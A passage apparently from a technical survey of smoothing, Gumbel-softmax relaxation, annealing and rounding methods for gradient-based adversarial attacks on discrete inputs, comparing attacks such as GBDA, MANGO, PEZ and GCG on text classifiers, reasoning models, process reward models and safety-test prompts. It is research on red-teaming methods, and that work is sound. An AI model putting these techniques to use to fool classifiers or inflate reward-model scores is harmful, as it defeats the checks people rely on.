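At temperature 0.01, nearly all the mixtures are practically "on" or "off", where the softmax is flat and the estimate is close to zero. The few in between give estimates with magnitudes up to 25, a hundred times the true slope. The steep drop in the section on continuous noise caused the same problem.

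The same trade-off appears in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), which differentiates simulations with many random discrete events. At temperature 0.1, the average estimate was close to the exact gradient. At temperature 1, individual estimates varied little, but their average drifted further from the exact gradient with each simulated time step. A temperature of 0.5 worked best for these simulations. *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) reports that, even with a lower limit on the temperature, occasional huge gradients disrupted training unless the experimenters capped them. The best temperature varies between problems, and many implementations lower it during the search.

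Andriyash and colleagues reduce the bias without lowering the temperature. They reweight the sampled slopes to cover the interval from "off" to "on" evenly on average. The graph attack described earlier is similar, since it averages gradients at several intermediate values of an edge. In the example with 1 + 2*z* − 3*z*², the reweighting gives the exact gradient at any temperature. With many switches, some error remains because the other switches still have fractional settings.

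### Straight-through gradients

The straight-through estimator feeds a real token to the network but computes the gradient as if the token were a soft mixture. In the Gumbel-softmax version, the network receives the winning token, *total* in the table above, and backpropagation uses the derivative of the softmax weights. The loss is computed on a real input, so the attacker can check directly whether the attack works.

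The gradient is still an approximation, because the network's slope at one token may differ from the effect of switching to another. For the switch with loss 1 + 2*z* − 3*z*², the slope is 2 at "off" and −4 at "on", while the actual change from off to on is −1. The basic straight-through estimator, without Gumbel noise, averages the two slopes, weighted by how often each setting occurs, giving 2 − 6*p*. This estimate is positive whenever *p* is below 1/3, so gradient descent then turns the switch off, even though "on" has the lower loss.

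A more recent method, ReinMax, averages the slopes at the two ends equally. In this example, it gives (2 − 4)/2 = −1, which is correct, as it is for any quadratic loss. But its estimates vary more than those of the straight-through estimator. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured standard deviations of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through on a generative model with discrete internal variables. They reduce ReinMax's variance by averaging over several draws of Gumbel noise that all pick the same token, an idea from *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020). With this averaging, each estimate takes about three times as long.

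### Which estimator works better in practice

Jang and colleagues compared estimators by training networks with random discrete units to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With ten-way units, the test loss was 73.1 for the score-function estimator, 59.7 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 59.0 for ordinary Gumbel-softmax. The comparison left out baselines built from other samples, so it understates what the score-function estimator can do. In the CatLog-Derivative paper's experiments, Gumbel-softmax needed considerable tuning to match the leave-one-out version of the score-function estimator.

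The best method also depends on the number of choices. Silva and White tested score-function methods on problems that included choosing which weights of a neural network to keep. These methods did well on small problems but much worse than the alternatives on large ones, even with 100 samples per step. Most of the alternatives were relaxations that start smooth and gradually become discrete, without any sampling. The same relaxations failed on some simple small problems, and Silva and White suspect that very large networks make the loss easier to follow between the discrete points.

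None of these experiments involved attacks, but their results suggest using Gumbel-softmax for a white-box attack on a text classifier with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, because the score-function estimator would need a great many samples. An attacker without access to gradients can't use Gumbel-softmax.

### Gumbel-softmax attacks on text

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* applied the technique to text classifiers in 2018. Its Gumbel Attack trains one network to choose which words to change and another to choose the replacements, then applies both to new texts without optimising each one separately. It was the fastest attack in the comparison, even counting training time, but usually weaker than Greedy Attack. Changing two words in each film review reduced the classifier's accuracy by 25 per cent with Gumbel Attack and by 75 per cent with Greedy Attack.

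The better-known attack is GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which Guo and colleagues published in 2021. For each text, it learns a separate list of token probabilities at every position. It minimises the margin loss plus two penalties. One uses a language model to discourage text that isn't fluent, and the other uses BERTScore to discourage changes of meaning. Both penalties can take mixtures of tokens as input, so gradients pass through them too.

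At each of 100 steps, the attack draws ten Gumbel-softmax mixtures for the whole text and averages their gradients, which makes 1,000 evaluations of the relaxed loss per text. The attack then draws up to 100 real texts, as described earlier, and stops at the first success. This whole process takes about 20 seconds.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 texts for each task. On the news dataset AG News, it cut the accuracy of the language model BERT from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent and that of GPT-2 from 94.8 to 6.6 per cent. Accuracy fell below 10 per cent for most other combinations of model and task. The researchers measured accuracy after converting the tokens to text and back, which changed about 2 per cent of the tokens but had little effect on the results.

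Part of this success comes from the repeated draws at the end. The attack on BERT made the model err on about 97 per cent of the texts it had classified correctly. If every draw had the same chance of working, a chance of only 3.6 per cent would produce that figure in 100 draws. The real chance may be much higher, but the published white-box results give only the accuracy after all the draws, when a single adversarial draw is enough for the attack on a text to succeed.

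Repeated draws also make the attack usable against other models. Guo and colleagues optimised the distribution on GPT-2, then submitted up to 1,000 texts to a BERT classifier that returned only labels. They compared the result with three earlier attacks that use the target's confidence scores:

| Attack | AG News accuracy | AG News queries | Yelp accuracy | Yelp queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | – | 97.3 | – |
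| GBDA, from GPT-2 | 8.8 | 107 | 2.6 | 43 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6 | 213 | 5.1 | 273 |
| TextFooler | 12.6 | 357 | 6.6 | 743 |
| BAE | 13.0 | 419 | 12.0 | 434 |

The query counts exclude the work on GPT-2, which requires a classifier trained on the same task. They also give a rough idea of how much the extra draws contribute. If the AG News average of 107 queries includes the failed attempts, those account for about 88 of the 107, because each used all 1,000 queries. The successful attempts would then have taken about 21 draws on average, although a few slow ones could have raised that figure. The same distributions also worked on ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. On AG News, they lowered ALBERT's accuracy to 7.5 per cent and RoBERTa's to 10.7 per cent.

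These results don't show how much the Gumbel noise contributed, because Guo and colleagues didn't compare their attack with one that optimises a single noiseless mixture. They did vary the two penalties, and found that a weaker similarity penalty made the texts transfer better. The attack can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and it learns a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is 1.5 million numbers, most of them for replacements it will never use. GBDA did poorly in some later comparisons.

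## How much randomness to use

Every smoothing method has a setting for its strength, such as a noise radius, a flip probability or a temperature. Too little randomness leaves the loss as rough as before. Too much makes the averaged loss a poor guide to the real one, pushes random draws over the change budget, and can make useful draws too rare to find. The best setting varies widely. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster, 2024) tuned the noise radius on six standard 100-variable test functions. The best value was 1 (the largest tried) for three functions, 0.01 for two and 0.001 (the smallest tried) for one.

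### Flip noise and joint patterns

Flip noise changes each on-off choice independently with a fixed probability ε. The attacker judges a setting by the average loss of its noisy copies. This average is the averaged loss *F* from the earlier section, with each probability restricted to ε (for "off") or 1 − ε (for "on").

To see what this does to the loss, write choice *i* as $s_i = 1$ if it is on and $s_i = -1$ if it is off. A flip reverses the sign, so the average after noise is $(1-\varepsilon)s_i - \varepsilon s_i = (1-2\varepsilon)s_i$. Because the flips are independent, the product of any *j* choices shrinks by that factor *j* times. With $\tilde s_i$ for the noisy choices,

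$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_{i=1}^{j} \tilde s_i\Bigr] = (1-2\varepsilon)^j \prod_{i=1}^{j} s_i.$$

This rule covers every loss, since any function of on-off choices is a sum of such products with fixed coefficients, as *Guessing with a Bit of Help* (2018) explains. For the two-switch example, the sum is

$$L = 2 - \tfrac12 s_A - \tfrac12 s_B - s_A s_B.$$

With ε = 0.10, the terms for single switches keep 80 per cent of their size and the joint term keeps 64 per cent. The loss with both switches on therefore rises from 0 to 2 − 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.56.

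Mathematicians call the sum of products a Fourier expansion and the averaging the noise operator. A paper on voting, *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions* (2009), defines the operator by its multipliers and notes that random flips give the same result. The multiplier falls quickly as more choices interact:

| Flip probability | 1 choice | 2 choices | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
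|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

A product of 20 choices changes sign whenever any one of them flips, so it makes the loss jump up and down with every change and gives a search no trend to follow. Flip noise of 10 per cent smooths the loss by almost erasing this product, while the separate effects of single choices keep most of their size. But an attack that works only when several choices coincide also depends on high-order products, and the noise shrinks those just as much.

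### The best attack can lose its place

In the *k*-switch example with five switches, the averaged loss under flip noise is $2 + 5(1-\varepsilon) - 7(1-\varepsilon)^5$ around "all on" and $2 + 5\varepsilon - 7\varepsilon^5$ around "all off":

| Flip probability | All on | All off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1.33 | 2.25 |
| 0.10 | 2.37 | 2.50 |
| 0.15 | 3.14 | 2.75 |

At 0.10, the true attack still has the lower averaged loss, but the order changes at about 0.11. At 0.15, the unchanged input has the lower averaged loss, so even a perfect optimiser would return an input that fails.

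The Fourier expansion explains the reversal. Products of an even number of choices are the same for "all on" and "all off", so only the odd ones affect the gap between them. The next table splits the loss of "all on" minus the loss of "all off" into those parts:

| Part of the loss | No noise | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single switches | 2.81 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Groups of three | −4.38 | −2.24 | −1.50 |
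| All five together | −0.44 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Total | −2.00 | −0.13 | 0.39 |

The effects of single switches favour "all off", while the effects of groups of switches favour the attack. The group effects are larger without noise, but they shrink faster as the flip probability rises. With four switches, the attack has the lower averaged loss until the flip probability reaches 0.21, and "all off" has the lower loss above that. With ten switches, the change happens at 0.023. With two or three, the attack has the lower averaged loss at every flip probability below one half.

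The noise doesn't remove the barrier either. At ε = 0.10, the averaged loss starts at 2.50 and goes to 3.30, 4.09, 4.85, 5.24 and 2.37 as the five switches turn on one at a time. The first step lowers the averaged loss only if the other switches are on by chance often enough. The thresholds for this are the same as for learned probabilities, so with four or more switches the flip probability would have to exceed one half.

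Learned probabilities avoid the reversal because the attacker can reduce the randomness to zero one choice at a time, but the attacker can still get stuck at "all off".

### When successful draws are rare

Suppose the loss is 0 when 20 particular switches are all on and 1 otherwise. If each is on with probability 1/2, about one draw in $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) succeeds. The averaged loss is $1 - 2^{-20}$, and its slope with respect to each of their probabilities is $-2^{-19}$. All 20 slopes have the right sign, so an attacker who knew them exactly could turn on all 20 switches and succeed.

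An attacker who has to sample sees a loss of 1 on almost every draw. After a million draws, the attacker has a 39 per cent chance of having seen no success, and needs 3.1 million draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Trying every combination takes at most 1,048,576 attempts. So the average contains the answer, but measuring it by sampling is no easier than exhaustive search. If each switch were on with probability 0.9, one draw in eight would succeed, but an attacker who could choose those probabilities would already know most of the solution.

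Near a solution, both too little and too much noise make a draw less likely to succeed. If 18 of the 20 switches are on, a draw succeeds when it flips the two remaining switches and leaves the others alone, which has probability $\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)^{18}$. At ε = 0.01, about one draw in 12,000 succeeds; at 0.10, one in 670; and at 0.30, one in 6,800. In general, the best flip probability is the share of choices that are still wrong. An attacker rarely knows that share, but it falls as the search progresses, which is a reason to reduce the noise over time.

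Weak continuous noise also requires more samples. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) gives a bound on the length of each estimate from Flaxman and colleagues' estimator, and this bound doubles when the noise radius halves.

### Noise uses up the change budget

With 100 sites, flipping each with 5 per cent probability makes five changes on average. If the budget is five changes, 38 per cent of draws around the unchanged text exceed it. Once an attack has chosen its five changes, the noise undoes a quarter of a change on average and adds 4.75 new ones, so only about 2 per cent of draws stay within the budget. The averaged loss then mostly measures the effect of changes that the attacker isn't allowed to make.

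Graphs have far more places to change. A graph with 2,000 nodes has about two million node pairs, and the attacker could add or remove an edge at any of them. If the graph has 5,000 edges and the budget is 5 per cent of them, the attacker may make 250 changes. Random flips stay within that number on average only if the flip probability is at most about 1 in 8,000. Noise that weak shrinks even a joint pattern of 20 choices by only 0.5 per cent, so it barely smooths the loss.

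Learned probabilities use the same budget more effectively because they can concentrate the randomness. With 100 sites, the attacker could give ten of them a probability of 1/2 and the rest zero, which makes five changes on average, the same as uniform flip noise of 5 per cent. Any two of those ten sites change together in one draw out of four, compared with one in 400 under the uniform noise. The attacker still has to choose the right ten sites, and many draws still exceed the budget.

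### From strong noise to weak noise

A common compromise is annealing, which starts with strong smoothing and gradually weakens it. (Simulated annealing, the search method mentioned earlier, is related but leaves the loss unchanged.) Duchi and colleagues, for example, gradually shrink the noise for convex losses. The general approach, known as homotopy or continuation, turns an easy function into the hard one in small steps and starts the search at each step from the previous solution. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization*, warn that the result can depend heavily on the schedule and that there is no clear rule for designing one.

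The method works especially well on $x^4 - 2x^2 + \cos(2\pi x)$, one of the functions that Starnes and colleagues plot. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 merges the function's four local minima into a single valley at 0. As the noise weakens, the valley splits in two, and following either branch leads to one of the original function's two lowest points, at about 0.54 and −0.54.

With five switches, the same procedure fails. At a flip probability of one half, every input has the same averaged loss. Just below one half, the terms that multiply several choices together have nearly vanished, and the loss depends almost entirely on each switch's average effect. Turning a switch on raises the loss on average, so the search begins at "all off". Once the flip probability falls below 0.11, "all on" has the lower averaged loss, but "all off" is still a local minimum, so the search stays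 there until the noise is gone. Starnes and colleagues warn that even a search that starts at the lowest point of the smoothed loss can follow its path into a local minimum.

### Conditions for a guarantee

Hazan and colleagues prove that annealing reaches the global minimum if the loss meets two conditions at every noise radius *u*. Halving the radius must move the lowest point of the smoothed loss by at most *u*/2. The smoothed loss must also be strongly convex within 3*u* of its lowest point, meaning it curves upwards there at least as much as a fixed parabola.

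The algorithm starts with a smoothing radius of half the search region's diameter and halves it after each stage. If the next radius is *v*, the current stage ends within *v*/2 of the lowest point of its smoothed loss. The lowest point of the next stage's smoothed loss is at most *v* from that point, so the next stage starts within 1.5*v* of it, well inside the region where the smoothed loss is bowl-shaped. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many gradient steps. If the algorithm can use only loss values and not gradients, it requires about sixteen times as many steps, and the total also grows with the square of the number of variables.

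An attacker can't easily check these conditions, and the theorem covers only continuous inputs. The five-switch loss violates the discrete counterpart of the first condition. Its lowest point jumps from "all off" to "all on" at a flip probability of 0.11, even though the noise has hardly changed.

Starnes and colleagues prove that a bounded non-convex function stays non-convex under any amount of Gaussian smoothing. A convex function on the whole space is either constant or unbounded above, and smoothing a bounded loss leaves it bounded. Many attack losses are bounded, including the 0-1 loss and the probability of the correct label. Their smoothed versions could still be convex inside a limited search region, which is all that Hazan and colleagues require.

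A continuous path is a weaker requirement. Lin and Yang's paper cites a theorem that Gaussian smoothing produces such a path for sufficiently smooth losses, but the path only connects points where the slope is zero, so it can end at a poor minimum. Following it closely is also slow, because each noise level requires a separate search. A faster method updates the solution and the noise radius together. According to *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing* (2024), the number of steps then grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of variables, but the method is only guaranteed to find a local optimum.

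Starnes and colleagues suggest raising the noise again when the search stalls. They also give a test for a bad stopping point. If the averaged loss there is lower than the true loss, some nearby input must have a lower loss. The same reasoning holds for flip noise, but the test can miss a bad stopping point. In the example with five switches, the averaged loss at "all off" is above the true loss of 2 at every flip probability below one half, so the test never detects the problem.

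For some discrete losses, the error from smoothing doesn't disappear even as the noise approaches zero. Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova trace this to ties in search rankings. If two documents have identical features, their scores are always equal, and any noise, however weak, puts each first half the time. The smoothed loss therefore averages the losses for the two orders, while the real loss counts the worse one. They needed a corrected form of smoothing to remove this error, and random noise in the optimiser's steps to guarantee a global optimum.

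### Giving more weight to low losses

The ordinary average gives a successful draw no more weight than a failed one. Gal, Wu Fung and Haber (2026), in *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy*, replace it with a soft minimum,

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp(-L/\lambda)\bigr],$$

where the lowest losses count most when λ is small. They developed it for continuous noise, but the formula works equally well with flips. In the five-switch example with ε = 0.15 and λ = 1, it gives 0.81 for "all on" and 2.50 for "all off", so the true attack is ahead again.

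With λ = 0.1, even the barrier disappears. Turning on the switches one at a time gives 0.95, 0.78, 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.08, and greedy search would go straight to the attack. The soft minimum corrects the error in the objective, but these values depend on draws in which all five switches are on. Starting from "all off", only about one draw in 13,000 has all five on, so a smaller sample would usually show the barrier again.

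Gal and colleagues compared the soft minimum with ordinary Gaussian homotopy on four continuous ten-variable test functions. On three of them, the soft minimum with gradient descent needed about 200 evaluations on average, while the ordinary method needed 3,200 to 3,900. On the fourth, it needed 3,067 and the ordinary method needed 3,141, although a version with a different optimiser needed only 562. They tuned the learning rate and the number of annealing steps for each function, which an attacker with limited queries couldn't do for every text.

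They also found that gradients become very small under the strongest smoothing, so in a separate experiment on recovering sparse signals, they began the schedule more than a third of the way along. Flip noise has the same problem when the flip probability is near one half, where the multipliers for all products approach zero.

### Evidence on schedules

Recent comparisons of schedules come from model training, where the discrete choices are codes or network weights, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. Their clearest result is that starting with too little randomness can do serious harm.

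*LGQ* (2026) studies a system that represents images with a vocabulary of 16,384 codes. With a constant temperature of 0.1, the system used only 4.33 per cent of the codes, and its reconstruction error was about twice that with a schedule that fell from 1.0 to 0.1. Starting at 0.5 also left most codes unused. Among schedules that started at 1.0 or above, the final temperature and the shape of the curve made little difference, and a constant temperature of 1.0 did about as well as the default schedule.

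Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, use Gumbel-softmax to learn programs made of discrete tokens. When their trained system searches for a new program, it begins at a high temperature to explore broadly, then lowers the temperature gradually. It also searches from several starting points to avoid local minima. An attacker facing the five-switch problem would need something similar, since slower cooling from the same start would still end at "all off".

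*Reservoir of Importance* (2026) learns which weights of a language model to keep. It got better predictions and higher accuracy with exponential cooling, which lowers the temperature quickly at first and slowly later, than with linear cooling.

Lowering the temperature doesn't always reduce smoothing. In *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026) choose image codes by optimising mixtures of them, whose weights are a softmax of adjustable scores divided by a temperature. For two codes with scores 1 and 0, the weights are 73 and 27 per cent at temperature 1, and 88 and 12 per cent at temperature 0.5. Doubling the scores at temperature 1 has the same effect. Kubaty and colleagues prove that the optimiser can therefore reach the same mixtures at every temperature, so the lowest achievable loss is also the same. Lowering the temperature only enlarges the optimiser's effective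 steps and pushes each mixture towards its highest-scoring code.

Gumbel-softmax differs from a plain softmax because its temperature also divides the random noise, so rescaling the scores can't reproduce its effect. A plain softmax becomes a true homotopy if the loss includes a reward for spreading out the probabilities and the attacker gradually reduces that reward. With four or more switches, though, this version also starts with probabilities near one half, and the average effect of each switch moves them to "all off".

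Annealing a plain softmax can still work well. Kubaty and colleagues tested it on images whose best codes they knew. With one image encoder, it achieved 97.5 per cent of the possible improvement but found the complete set of best codes for only 57 per cent of the images. With another, it achieved 96.2 per cent of the possible improvement and found the complete set for 75 per cent of the images.

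## Turning the optimised solution back into a discrete input

A search can reach a low loss at a fractional point that has no good discrete input nearby. *Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming* (2026) describes the same problem in integer programming, where the variables must be whole numbers. Whether an attack still works after rounding depends partly on how the attacker rounds.

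### Four ways to round

Thresholding keeps the option with the largest weight at each site. Some attacks optimise an embedding directly and have no weights to compare, so they use nearest-embedding projection, which picks the token whose embedding is closest to the optimised one. The two rules can disagree. Suppose *count*, *total* and *index* have one-dimensional embeddings of −1, 0.1 and 1, and weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The mixture's embedding is −0.025. Thresholding picks *count*, while projection picks *total*, which has the smallest weight. If the loss changes smoothly with the embedding, *total* is the safer choice because it shifts the network's input by 0.125 instead of 0.975.

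Sampling draws several inputs from the weights, and the attacker keeps the one with the lowest true loss. This helps when the search ends with probabilities that are not close to 0 or 1. In the two-switch example, suppose each switch ends with a 0.45 probability of being on. Thresholding turns both off, for a loss of 2. A random draw turns both on about 20 per cent of the time, so ten draws find the attack about 90 per cent of the time. But sampling works badly when an attack needs specific tokens at many sites. With 100 sites and a probability of 0.9 for the right token at each, thresholding finds the attack immediately, while only about one draw in 38,000 gets every token right.

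Token-by-token quantisation fixes choices one at a time, like the earlier method, but the optimiser adjusts the remaining sites after each rounding. With both switches at 0.45, it turns on A and then B, so it finds the attack that thresholding misses.

*Attack by Unlearning* (2026), a paper on graph attacks, warns against rounding after every step because this can erase small updates. If an update raises an edge from 0 to 0.2, rounding returns it to 0. The paper's attack therefore rounds only at the end. PEZ, a method described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), instead keeps an unrounded copy of the embeddings. It computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens but applies it to the unrounded copy, so small updates add up until they change a token.

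### How wide the region of low loss must be

Let *r* be the distance from an optimised embedding to the embedding of the token that replaces it. Rounding one token keeps the loss low if every point within *r* of the solution has a low loss. Rounding *n* tokens, each at distance *r* from its replacement, moves the whole input by *r*√*n*, so the low-loss region must be five times as wide for 25 tokens as for one.

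Smoothing should help with projection because it favours wide regions of low loss. Suppose the only two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1. The loss is 0 between 0.35 and 0.45, 0.1 between 0.8 and 1.2, and 1 everywhere else. Without noise, the loss is lowest in the narrow region, and projection moves a solution there to the token at 0, where the loss is 1. With uniform noise of radius 0.2, the averaged loss is 0.75 at the centre of the narrow region and 0.1 at the centre of the wide one. The smoothed loss is therefore lowest at 1, which is already a token and has a loss of 0.1.

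If the second token were at 1.3 instead, the smoothed search would still end at 1, and projection would move the result to 1.3, where the loss is 1. The averaged loss does not depend on where the tokens are. A wide region is certain to contain a token only if it is wider than the gaps between tokens. Attacks that average the loss over real inputs avoid this problem because they never evaluate points between tokens.

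### Projecting a single embedding

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether noise makes projection work. They optimised one embedding for the language model R1-Llama, then replaced it with the embedding of the nearest token. The attack loss typically returned to its level before optimisation.

The low-loss region had some width, because the loss stayed low near each end of the line between two separately trained successful embeddings. After projection, however, the loss was high along the whole line, including both ends.

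A further experiment added Gaussian noise to the embedding at every training step. Training converged with noise standard deviations up to 0.2, about ten times the 0.02 spread of the model's embedding weights. The loss after projection was still high at every noise level.

An embedding can tolerate long random moves and still fail after a much shorter move in one specific direction, which may explain this failure. R1-Llama's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate has a total length of about 12.8, while two typical tokens are only about 1.8 apart. But the noise is spread over all the coordinates, so its standard deviation along any one direction is only 0.2. A step of 1.8 towards a particular token is nine standard deviations, which training almost never samples. The optimiser may also have lengthened the embedding until the noise was small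 in comparison. The training curves plot only the loss, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

Projecting during training failed as well. Every 300 steps, Zhang and colleagues replaced the embedding with the nearest token's, discarding the unrounded embedding that PEZ would keep. The loss jumped at each projection and then recovered, but the jumps didn't shrink. Other distance measures didn't help either.

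These results cover one objective, one model and one embedding. Perhaps no single token achieves a low loss for that objective, in which case every rounding method would fail. Trying each of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would show whether any does.

### Annealing towards real tokens

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had more success in a later experiment by pushing the search towards real tokens as it ran. Their paper, *Reward Under Attack*, studies process reward models, which score the steps of a solution to a mathematics problem. They searched for tokens that raise the score of flawed solutions, so the attack loss is the negative of the score.

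They used Gumbel-softmax with a penalty on entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. Two tokens with equal weights have an entropy of 0.69, and a one-hot vector has an entropy of 0. Over 1,000 steps, they raised the penalty's weight from 0.0001 to 0.1 and kept the temperature at 1. The table gives the best average score on the eight solutions used in the search:

| Tokens added | Skywork-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
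|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

The attack worked very well on the smallest model, Skywork-1.5B, slightly on Skywork-7B and not at all on Qwen-7B. The paper's introduction mentions scores above 0.9 without limiting them to one model, but only Skywork-1.5B reached that level in this experiment. On solutions to eight new problems, the same 100 tokens raised Skywork-1.5B's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 but lowered Qwen-7B's from 0.287 to 0.245.

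Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to its scoring rule, which gives a solution the score of its worst step. Raising one step's score doesn't help if another's stays low. But the search may also have failed. On Skywork-7B, 100 tokens did no better than 50, and a single token gave a lower score than none. A greedy search on the same models would help show whether they are robust or just hard for this optimiser.

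The single-token results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues. On Skywork-1.5B, one unrestricted embedding raised the score substantially, while one real token raised it by only 0.05. The success came with long sequences, which allow many more combinations.

### Rounding one token at a time

Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, tested the rounding step more directly. Their attack, MANGO, optimises token probabilities with the same loss as GBDA, the Gumbel-softmax attack on text described earlier. It then rounds the position with the highest entropy. To do this, it shortlists up to five tokens by probability and gradient direction, computes the loss for each, and sets the position to the best one. The optimiser adjusts the remaining positions before MANGO rounds the next one.

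Rounding the least certain position first gave better results than starting with the most certain one. Gaiński and Bałazy argue that rounding an uncertain position does the most damage, so it should happen while many other positions can still be adjusted to compensate.

They also ran a version that rounds all positions at once. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the language model BERT after each attack, on 1,000 texts per task. BERT-Attack and BAE are word-substitution searches that need no gradients.

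| Task | No attack | All at once | GBDA | MANGO | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 99.6 | 43.7 | 12.9 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 12.6 |
| IMDB | 98.2 | 30.5 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Yelp | 99.9 | 35.1 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| MNLI, premise | 94.7 | 31.6 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 94.7 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Rounding one token at a time, as MANGO does, was far better than rounding them all at once. It also beat GBDA on every task except Yelp. On AG News, MANGO used 496 queries on average and GBDA used 1,098, so the advantage there didn't come from extra computation. Rounding all at once took only about 100 queries, so the comparison between the two rounding methods is less even. MANGO needs more queries on long texts, such as 1,647 on IMDB.

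The losses on nine IMDB reviews support the geometric argument for smoothing. The version without Gumbel noise reached the lowest loss during optimisation, but its loss rose sharply after rounding. GBDA's relaxed loss was higher, but rounding raised it much less. The noise made the relaxed problem harder but kept the solution closer to real text.

Smoothing didn't give GBDA a clear lead over word substitution. BAE, a word-substitution attack, left the model with lower accuracy than GBDA did on four of the five tasks and used fewer queries on all five. The word-substitution attacks stop as soon as the model errs, whereas GBDA and MANGO continue in order to raise the model's confidence in the wrong answer, so the query counts aren't quite comparable.

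### Greedy search on language models

Wang, Wang and Shang (2025), in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, criticise GBDA's objective itself. An attacker needs only one text with a low loss, but GBDA minimises the average loss over a distribution of texts. Suppose one distribution gives losses of 0 and 3 equally often, and another always gives 1. The second has the lower average, but only the first contains a successful attack, which a few draws would find. This conflict disappears at the global minimum, but it can misdirect a search that stops earlier.

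Their alternative keeps the probabilities but tracks a single sampled text. Each step changes the probabilities and the Gumbel noise at one position, and the search accepts the change only if the resulting loss beats those of recent candidates. They compared this method with plain Gumbel-softmax and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) on the related task of finding prompts that help GPT-2 Large classify texts. GCG was more accurate than Gumbel-softmax on all six datasets, by 3 to 20 percentage points. Their method beat GCG on five of the six, by at most 4 points.

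The acceptance rule seems to matter a lot. On a smaller model, removing it lowered accuracy from 88 to 75 per cent on one dataset and from 84 to 68 per cent on another, but raised it on a third. Wang and colleagues also tested how well the hybrid could force two larger models to produce chosen outputs. It matched or beat GCG in every setting, but they did not include plain Gumbel-softmax in that test.

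*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) is a more recent comparison and the best controlled. It tested 14 search methods on four open language models, with 15 safety-test prompts and three random seeds for each. Every run had the same limit of 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly what one original GCG run uses. Ranked by the lowest loss each method reached, GBDA and PEZ were near the bottom. The best method, a variant of GCG called PAL, had an average rank of about 3, and GCG averaged about 4.5. The order was similar with lower compute limits and in attacks on embedding models.

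Greedy methods weren't uniformly better, since HotFlip came last. A version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers had an average rank of about 5, almost as good as GCG's. Checking many real candidates may therefore matter more than shortlisting them with a good gradient. However, ranks don't show how large the differences in loss were, and Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't tune each method for each model.

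An earlier competition shows how much tuning can matter. In 2023, teams searched for inputs that make a language model produce given strings, using at most two days of computing on an A100 GPU. Maloyan and colleagues report scores from 0 to 1 for how closely the outputs matched the targets. PEZ scored 0.052, GBDA 0.056 and the default version of GCG 0.068, while the winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987. Scores thus differed far more between versions of greedy search than between default GCG and the relaxations. One team also found that it could speed up the search for one target by starting from a known solution for another, which the default methods did not do.

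### Greedy search on graphs and code

A common greedy attack on graphs flips the edge with the most promising gradient, then recomputes the gradient. *BinarizedAttack* (2021) describes a version that never changes the same edge twice, so it can't undo a mistake. The attack must also check that the gradient's sign matches the only change possible at each edge.

This search is quick because a budget of 20 edges takes only 20 steps. *From Bi-Level to One-Level* (2022) argues that this is a weakness, since the attack stops optimising after so few steps. Relaxing the edges lets gradient descent run until it converges, but this approach does not account for the gap between fractional and actual edges. Both papers propose an iterative gradient method to close this gap.

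*Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that choosing edges by gradient alone can weaken an attack. A gradient can mispredict the effect of a whole flip. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing the true loss before accepting a flip.

The evolutionary search of Akhondzadeh and colleagues works only with discrete graphs, and it beat the relaxed attack PRBCD when the attacker could change two or more edges. For code, Srikant and colleagues compared smoothed and unsmoothed relaxations but didn't test a greedy search over sites and names, so their results don't show whether relaxation or greedy search works better.

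### When greedy search is enough

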